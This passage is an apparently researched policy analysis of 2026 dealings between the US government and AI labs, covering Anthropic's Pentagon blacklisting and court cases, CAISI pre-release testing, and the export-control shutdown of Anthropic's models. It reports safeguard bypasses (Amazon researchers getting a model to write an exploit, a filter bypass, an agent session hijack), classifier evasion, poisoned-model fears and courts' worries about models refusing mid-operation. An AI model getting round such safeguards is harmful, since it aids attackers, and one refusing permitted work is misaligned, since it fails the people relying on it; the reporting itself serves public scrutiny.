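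The Pentagon can also hurt a lab that refuses. When it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it ordered the military and defense contractors to stop using the company's products, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has more to lose than most, since it hopes to go public and has offered the government shares. Even without an explicit threat, its executives would see that a public fight with Hegseth could endanger both plans.

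Having eight suppliers also helps the Pentagon because officials can turn to another lab if one refuses a request, so the refusal may prevent nothing. Warren's July letter cites a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations. In February, employees at Google and OpenAI signed a petition asking their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. If all the leading labs had kept those limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to drop them.

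The labs also have leverage. The Pentagon can get new models within 30 days only if their developers cooperate, and over a million people at the department have become used to AI tools. This may help explain why OpenAI was able to add its surveillance clause three days after signing. But the Pentagon is deliberately making each supplier easier to replace, which weakens that leverage.

### Congress and the defense bill

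In a letter of July 6, 2026, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight agreements and whether they were identical. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies limits that it had denied to Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She set a deadline of July 20. She mainly objected that Congress could not judge the safeguards without seeing them. If the Pentagon had given OpenAI limits that it refused Anthropic, that would suggest the earlier dispute was about something other than military need.

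Congress has a stronger tool in the annual defense authorization bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June that would require systems to let human operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they select targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill would do less than rival proposals to prevent domestic surveillance, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

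The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would fill an important gap, because the current labs' models are more likely to suggest targets to an officer than to fire a weapon. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to guarantee people at least five seconds to consider a machine's recommendation, which is enough time to reject an obvious mistake but not to check whether a building is a school.

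Since the contracts allow only lawful uses, each new legal limit would automatically narrow what the Pentagon may do with all eight companies' products. The Senate committee's bill would also make the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement, so the Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive it.

But the limits are not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's. Members were still fighting over other parts of the bill on November 12, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). Even if the limits pass, Congress will need to know how the military uses the models to enforce them, and the Pentagon's secrecy makes that hard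 to find out.

### Did the contracts change the labs?

OpenAI and Google dropped restrictions on military work before they won the July 2025 contracts. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" until early 2024. Google adopted principles against weapons and surveillance after staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. It removed those limits in February 2025. The 2025 contracts cannot have caused either change directly, though both companies may have hoped for such work. They were also competing with each other and with labs that had fewer restrictions.

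Staff now seem to have less influence. Google gave up Project Maven after the 2018 protests, but it signed the 2026 agreement even though more than 600 employees had urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified work. Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. However, Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon program on drone swarms.

The talks over classified networks give better evidence that the Pentagon influenced the labs. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on February 26 that the company was exploring classified work with the same guardrails as Anthropic. The next day OpenAI signed a contract for "all lawful purposes," and it later argued that its technical controls protected people better than Anthropic's original terms. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed." The Pentagon's demand most likely explains the broad wording, since its strategy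 had required officials to obtain almost exactly that language.

The effect on accidents is much harder to judge. The published terms don't require a lab to weaken its public models or skip a test before releasing them, and the risk forecasts could help officials spot dangers early. Google has reportedly promised to change its filters on request, which could make its military version more dangerous, but only if the government asks for such changes. The redacted oversight section and the final text of P00003 would reveal more about OpenAI's safeguards than either side's public statements have.

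## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and its blacklisting

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the US government exclude a supplier on national-security grounds. No American company had received that label before.

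### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave other customers, and let it use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence. But Anthropic always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon knew about both bans when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a contract in July 2025.

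The conflict began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. From December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, but the press reported the dispute in January, the same month Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use."

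Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but added that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The act can force companies to supply what the military needs.

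Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump posted his order to federal agencies, which gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) later explained that under this ban, a company that used Claude in its customer service chatbot could not have been a defense contractor.

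Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The arguments over the two limits

Anthropic argued against autonomous weapons mainly because, as Amodei told the Pentagon, Claude was not yet reliable enough for work in which mistakes could be so grave. A model that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier could fire before anyone noticed the error. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons therefore concerns accidents as well as military use.

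Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency that bought a whole city's phone location records once needed thousands of analysts to follow everyone in them, but a model could do this overnight. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups warned that using AI on the government's huge collections of personal data could invade privacy, discourage free speech and make discriminatory profiling easier (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

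The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but argues that it cannot expect to become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If forty drones are flying toward a warship, its captain cannot wait for someone in San Francisco to answer the phone. A written exception for drone and missile defense would have solved that problem, but the Pentagon could reasonably worry about emergencies that nobody had anticipated.

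These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they aren't reasons for a defense contractor to stop using Claude to answer its customers' questions.

### Two laws against sabotage

Congress passed the older of the two laws, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after senators warned in 2010 that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The laws are similar, but they define supply-chain risk differently in ways that mattered in court.

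| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main safeguard | Written findings and a report to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which can come afterward in urgent cases |
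| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |

Both laws also require a finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. A company that hid a switch in its routers that let China turn them off would clearly fall under either law. Anthropic's limits fit much less clearly, because the company wrote them into its contracts and defended them in public.

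### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that § 3252 concerns covert acts by adversaries, not open disagreement about contract terms.

The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it.

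The government then changed its argument and said the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Its lawyers added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would check hardware (Huamani, 2026). They are right that tests can miss hidden behavior, but this is equally true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

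Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo supports her conclusion. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." When Hegseth announced the sanctions, one day after Amodei's statement, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. However, Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years, and the court found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

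Officials also acted as if they did not believe their own warnings. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a danger. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and news reports cited in the case said the NSA had started using it.

The Pentagon also departed from its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling limits how the government may punish a lab but does not oblige the government to accept the lab's terms, because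 the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. The court upheld the exclusion 2–1 on September 25.

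In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on Anthropic's ability to shape Claude before delivery. He wrote that the company builds restrictions into the model to prevent tasks it disapproves of, and that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would "perform as needed and intended." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

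This argument is better than Michael's because it doesn't require Anthropic to have access to the Pentagon's systems. A model that Anthropic trained to avoid helping with mass surveillance could mistake a search for enemy radio operators for a search of civilians' calls and refuse at a critical moment, even if nobody at the company had changed it since delivery.

But there is little evidence that this was likely. The refusal that the government cited most often in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive questioned how the military was using Claude but took no known step to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Katsas only had to find that the Pentagon had enough support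 for its concern, not that Claude would fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as leaving it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

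Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), she thought the law was about suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data from it. The law's history concerns hostile states rather than a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for taking the meaning of key words from a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

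Henderson's reading seems more natural. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary," which helps the majority, but "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage. If that phrase also covers limits that a supplier discloses, it could cover an accounting program that locks when its license expires. Still, the majority's reading is not absurd, because a refusal does "deny" the user a function, which is one of the harms the law names.

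### Why the courts disagreed

The different wording explains part of the split, but the courts also reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which were broader and used openly angry language. A judge could uphold the narrow measure and strike down the others without contradiction.

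But the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and different wording cannot explain that. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas thought it was a customer rejecting a supplier's terms. Both were partly right. The Pentagon plainly wanted the contract term, and it would probably have stopped buying Claude if Anthropic refused the term, even if Amodei had never spoken to a reporter. The wider sanctions are much harder to explain without the public argument.

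Together, the two rulings leave Anthropic with most of the government open to it, but not the Pentagon:

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Everyone who does business with the military | Blocked |
| § 3252 designation | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national-security systems | Struck down |
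| § 4713 exclusion | The Pentagon and its contractors' work for it | In force |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to agree with Anthropic.

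The case was still open in November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How quickly the government could leave

Civilian agencies moved fastest to cut off Claude. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, the Office of Personnel Management and others had started to do so, although none of them had quarreled with Anthropic about weapons. The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The General Services Administration, which had agreed in 2025 to offer Claude across all three branches of government, removed it from its own AI site. Lin's injunction in March then restored the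 earlier position.

The military found it harder to stop using Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that Claude was still Central Command's main AI tool when the United States struck Iran in March 2026. Officers used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles through Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir. Maven depended on Claude so heavily that the military could not remove it quickly.

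The reports from Iran weaken both sides' public claims. The Pentagon relied in combat on a model whose maker it had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. The reports also show that Anthropic's two limits did little to restrict ordinary warfare, since Claude could help people choose targets without breaking either.

By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to its chief technology officer, who expected to move the rest by the end of that month. This pace roughly matched the 180 days officials had allowed in March. A customer that can replace an important supplier in half a year, even during a war, has a strong negotiating position, and the other labs can see this too.

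### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's yearly value. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the sanctions meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

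Anthropic kept growing despite these early losses. The government told Lin that the company's revenue had risen in the spring and that its valuation had increased. By July, Deutscher's valuation of a 5 percent stake implied that the company was worth about $965 billion, more than OpenAI. Lin gave these figures little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic since March. She was right that they don't reveal what the sanctions would have done at full strength, but they do show that a very successful lab can survive a fight with the Pentagon if a court steps in within a month.

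Anthropic told the courts that the label had also damaged its reputation. But employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, retired military officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups filed briefs supporting it in Washington, while only Thayer filed one for the government. The briefs are a sign of how lawyers, officials and the industry saw the case, but they are little evidence of what the general public thought.

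A smaller lab could not count on the same outcome. If a start-up earned half its revenue from defense contractors and they all left, it might run out of money before a judge could rule. To avoid that risk, its investors would probably tell it to accept the Pentagon's terms.

### Did the government punish safety?

The government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits to military and surveillance use. It did not ask the company to stop its alignment work or skip tests for dangerous abilities. Amodei could have signed the Pentagon's contract without losing any safety researchers. On that view, the episode discourages labs from refusing certain customers but gives them no reason to build models less carefully.

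But limits on use and work on alignment overlap in practice. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because its testing showed Claude was not reliable enough. Safety testing is meant to lead labs to refuse dangerous uses like this. If the customer can punish a lab for refusing, the lab has less reason to run the tests, or at least to record the results.

The government went further in court, where its lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that the company could not have escaped the sanctions just by signing. The D.C. Circuit also treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as part of the risk, and its opinion mentions the company's work to stop Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Every leading lab trains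 its models to refuse some requests. The ruling does not forbid this, but it lets an agency cite such training when it excludes a supplier with which it is in a dispute.

The heads of other agencies can also use § 4713. If a lab's model kept refusing to help an immigration agency search people's social media posts, the agency could try the same argument. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

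Trump's June memorandum on military AI creates a more direct problem for preventing accidents. It requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on. This is sensible because nobody wants a targeting tool to change overnight. But if a lab discovers that a simple trick makes its model reveal classified data, it may have to wait for permission to fix the flaw. The rule is much safer if officials can approve urgent repairs within hours.

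The threat of sanctions could influence even a lab that has never argued with the Pentagon. For example, if its executives think refusing a contract term carries a one in five chance of sanctions that would cost $2 billion, the expected penalty is $400 million, four times the yearly value of one of the 2025 contracts. Losing the contract itself would add to that. Lin's rulings lower the estimate of the expected penalty, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling raises it.

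Other evidence also suggests that the government does not object to careful labs in general. It continued to work with Anthropic on Mythos, including on defending critical software, and Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company. Officials seem to have wanted Anthropic's most capable systems as much as before, but without the company's conditions.

### What happened to safeguards at other labs

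Some of the Pentagon's new suppliers offer protection at least as strong as Anthropic's was. The usage policy that Anthropic defended was only a promise by the customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not block anything. Anthropic could not read the scores, so it might never have known if an officer had used Claude to track American protesters.

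If OpenAI kept control of its own safeguards, as it says, the military's move from Claude to ChatGPT replaced a clear rule that Anthropic could not enforce with vaguer rules that OpenAI can partly enforce. OpenAI also strengthened its surveillance clause three days after signing, during the public argument about Anthropic. That attention probably helped bring about the change, because OpenAI had to explain why it had signed a deal that its competitor had refused.

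Google seems to have done the opposite, reportedly agreeing to adjust its filters when the government asks. It signed after Anthropic was sanctioned, which fits the theory that the sanctions frightened other labs. But Google had dropped its ban on weapons work a year earlier, so it might well have accepted the same terms anyway. xAI agreed to all lawful uses before the sanctions began, so they cannot explain its decision.

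The overall effect on safeguards is therefore mixed. The military lost a supplier that ruled out two dangerous uses, but at least one of its replacements may have better technical controls. No public evidence shows that the dispute led a competitor to weaken the model it sells to its other customers.

### The dropped promise to pause

In the same month as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. That commitment was meant to prevent accidents and misuse, so if the Pentagon had caused the change, it would be far stronger evidence that government customers weaken safety than anything in the dispute over contract terms.

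There is no direct evidence of a link. Lin's order describes three months of emails, the meeting with Hegseth and the memo that justified the designation, and none of these mentions a demand that Anthropic keep training or give up its right to pause. It would also have been a strange concession, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on use. Anthropic refused to drop either, and giving up a different promise would not have satisfied him.

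Competition is a simpler explanation. Even before the Pentagon made any demands, a lab that stopped for six months while others continued would have lost customers and influence, and the others would still have released equally dangerous models.

The Pentagon may still have influenced the change indirectly. Hegseth's strategy favored fast suppliers, and a lab that might stop training for a year is less attractive to a customer in a hurry. An internal Anthropic document naming the Pentagon as a reason for the change would confirm the influence. Without one, only timing connects the two events. The link between Anthropic's refusal and the sanctions, by contrast, is clear because Trump and Hegseth announced it themselves.

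## US government testing and control of model releases

The US government tests some AI models before the public can use them, and in 2026 it began to influence when companies release them. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of one of its own. No law required either company to get permission before releasing a model.

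The case for partnership between labs and the government is strongest in testing. A lab knows its own model but may not know what a bomb designer or a foreign spy would try to do with it. Many of the people who do know work for the government and cannot discuss it freely. In a partnership, they can examine the model with the lab before its release.

### What CAISI tests

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading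 models.

CAISI concentrates on abilities that matter for national security. Developers often give it versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, because refusals can hide dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to break into a hospital's network, testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or might use it in response to a cleverer prompt. Testing a version without safeguards shows whether it has the skill. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems, where these experts can ask questions that they could not legally type into a commercial chatbot.

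The best-known test results come from the companies' own reports. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. By combining them, an attacker could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. This worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had found a general way to get past its filters, which led the company to redesign them.

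These findings led to changes in safeguards but not in release dates. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but names none, and it has not said whether any of the 40 evaluations delayed a model. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI finds serious problems or how often labs ignore them.

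### A detector for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, illustrates what a partnership can do that a regulation cannot. The NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that they had jointly built a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones.

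The NNSA could not give Anthropic classified details of how to build a bomb, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. So the agency wrote an unclassified list of warning signs, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The company then tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts and compared the results with the agency's expert labels. The classifier should flag a question about shaping the core of a weapon, for example, but not a student's question about how a reactor makes electricity.

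The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives its overall accuracy as 96 percent. A disguise that fools the classifier once is likely to fool it again, so someone who asked three weapons questions would probably escape notice more often than the once in 7,000 tries expected if its mistakes were independent.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, a perfect score could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a million innocent conversations about nuclear power would produce 10,000 false alarms. When Anthropic started using the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East.

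Still, the project made Claude harder to misuse without delaying a release. Congress could require every lab to have such a filter, but someone would have to tell the labs what it should detect. The partnership also made safety work cheaper for Anthropic, and when a company already wants to do that work, lowering its cost is a better incentive than a threat.

### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began planning a wider system of reviews. Trump refused to sign a draft order on May 21, reportedly after his former adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The revised order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in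 the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The NSA director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners," which the developer and the government select together. A partner such as a bank could use the model to find and fix holes in its software before criminals get a similar tool.

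The public may wait longer than 30 days for a model, because the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get it. If a lab gives officials a model on October 1, its partners might have to wait until October 31, and everyone else would get it some time after that. The order does not say how long the partner stage should last.

Trump issued the order under his general authority as president. Just Security points out that it invokes no statute, and that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without one. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. But this disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department could still use export law against a model, and it did so ten days later.

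The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the order. It argues that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for measuring when a model becomes dangerous, and that the order starts to build one. This is the best argument for the order, because such tests take time to write and Congress could later attach legal duties to them. For now, developers can decline to take part.

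### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

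On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launch.

Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the ban did not deny these capabilities to attackers willing to use another model. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

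Although the leak was harmless, one of Fable's safeguards had failed within days, so officials had reason to wonder about the others. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A short pause to check the safeguards was defensible. It is harder to see why the pause should apply to harmless users abroad when criminals in the United States were exempt.

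Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners," according to a letter described in Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce." Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

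The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier work, but the government had more access after the dispute than before it.

### Export law as a brake on AI

Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. That regulation addresses the risk that goods will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadians.

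An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds export law a "strained fit" for another reason. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. But a French student in Ohio who uses Fable receives only the model's answers, which do not exist until she asks a question. The department has said that such potential access does not count as an export. It could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

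Anthropic negotiated instead of testing these arguments in court. A company losing sales every day has little reason to wait for a ruling, even if it expects to win.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 before launching it on June 26. At their request, it limited the launch to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

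The government has not published a legal basis for the request and did not need one, since OpenAI agreed. The company objected to making such reviews permanent, according to RANE (2026). Neither side has said what officials tested during those 12 days or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

OpenAI's decision to accept 12 days of limited sales makes sense only if it feared something worse than a delay. Anthropic's models were shut down for 19 days. If only the number of days mattered, accepting would have been the better choice only if OpenAI saw at least a 63 percent chance of the same punishment for refusing. But a shutdown after launch also breaks the products that customers have already built on a model, and nobody knew in June that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 19 days.

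### A license in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system." He gives his reasons in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company can release it to everyone. Although no single step amounts to a license, he argues that together they do, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic.

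The June 2 order has drawn similar criticism from people with very different politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress, calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime."

The best support for this view comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). A review is no longer voluntary when the official who controls exports reminds companies that might skip it that he can restrict their models.

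Conner overstates the conflict in calling the June 12 order a "stark contradiction" of the June 2 order, because the disclaimer is narrow and the government has not publicly punished a lab for declining a review. But the description fits the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was ready to release but held back until officials approved it.

An ordinary licensing system also protects applicants. A drug company knows what evidence it must submit and roughly how long the regulator will take, and it can challenge the written decision. The AI labs got the restrictions without these protections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this arrangement "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials act after a release and follow no clear rule.

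### Reviews that cover only hacking

The June 2 order addresses one part of safety, preventing the misuse of models for hacking. Whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability. A model that is mediocre at hacking would not be covered even if it were very good at designing biological viruses or tended to deceive the people testing it. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

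CAISI's voluntary agreements are broader, and testing under them could catch some of these problems. But a lab has less reason to worry about a weakness that the main review doesn't cover. If it has ten engineers to prepare a model for release, it will probably assign more of them to the tests that can hold back the release.

Putting the NSA in charge also creates a conflict of interest. The agency has excellent hackers who can judge a model's hacking skill, but it also breaks into foreign networks and was reportedly already using Mythos. It therefore benefits from early access whether or not the review makes anyone safer.

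### Thirty records, none released

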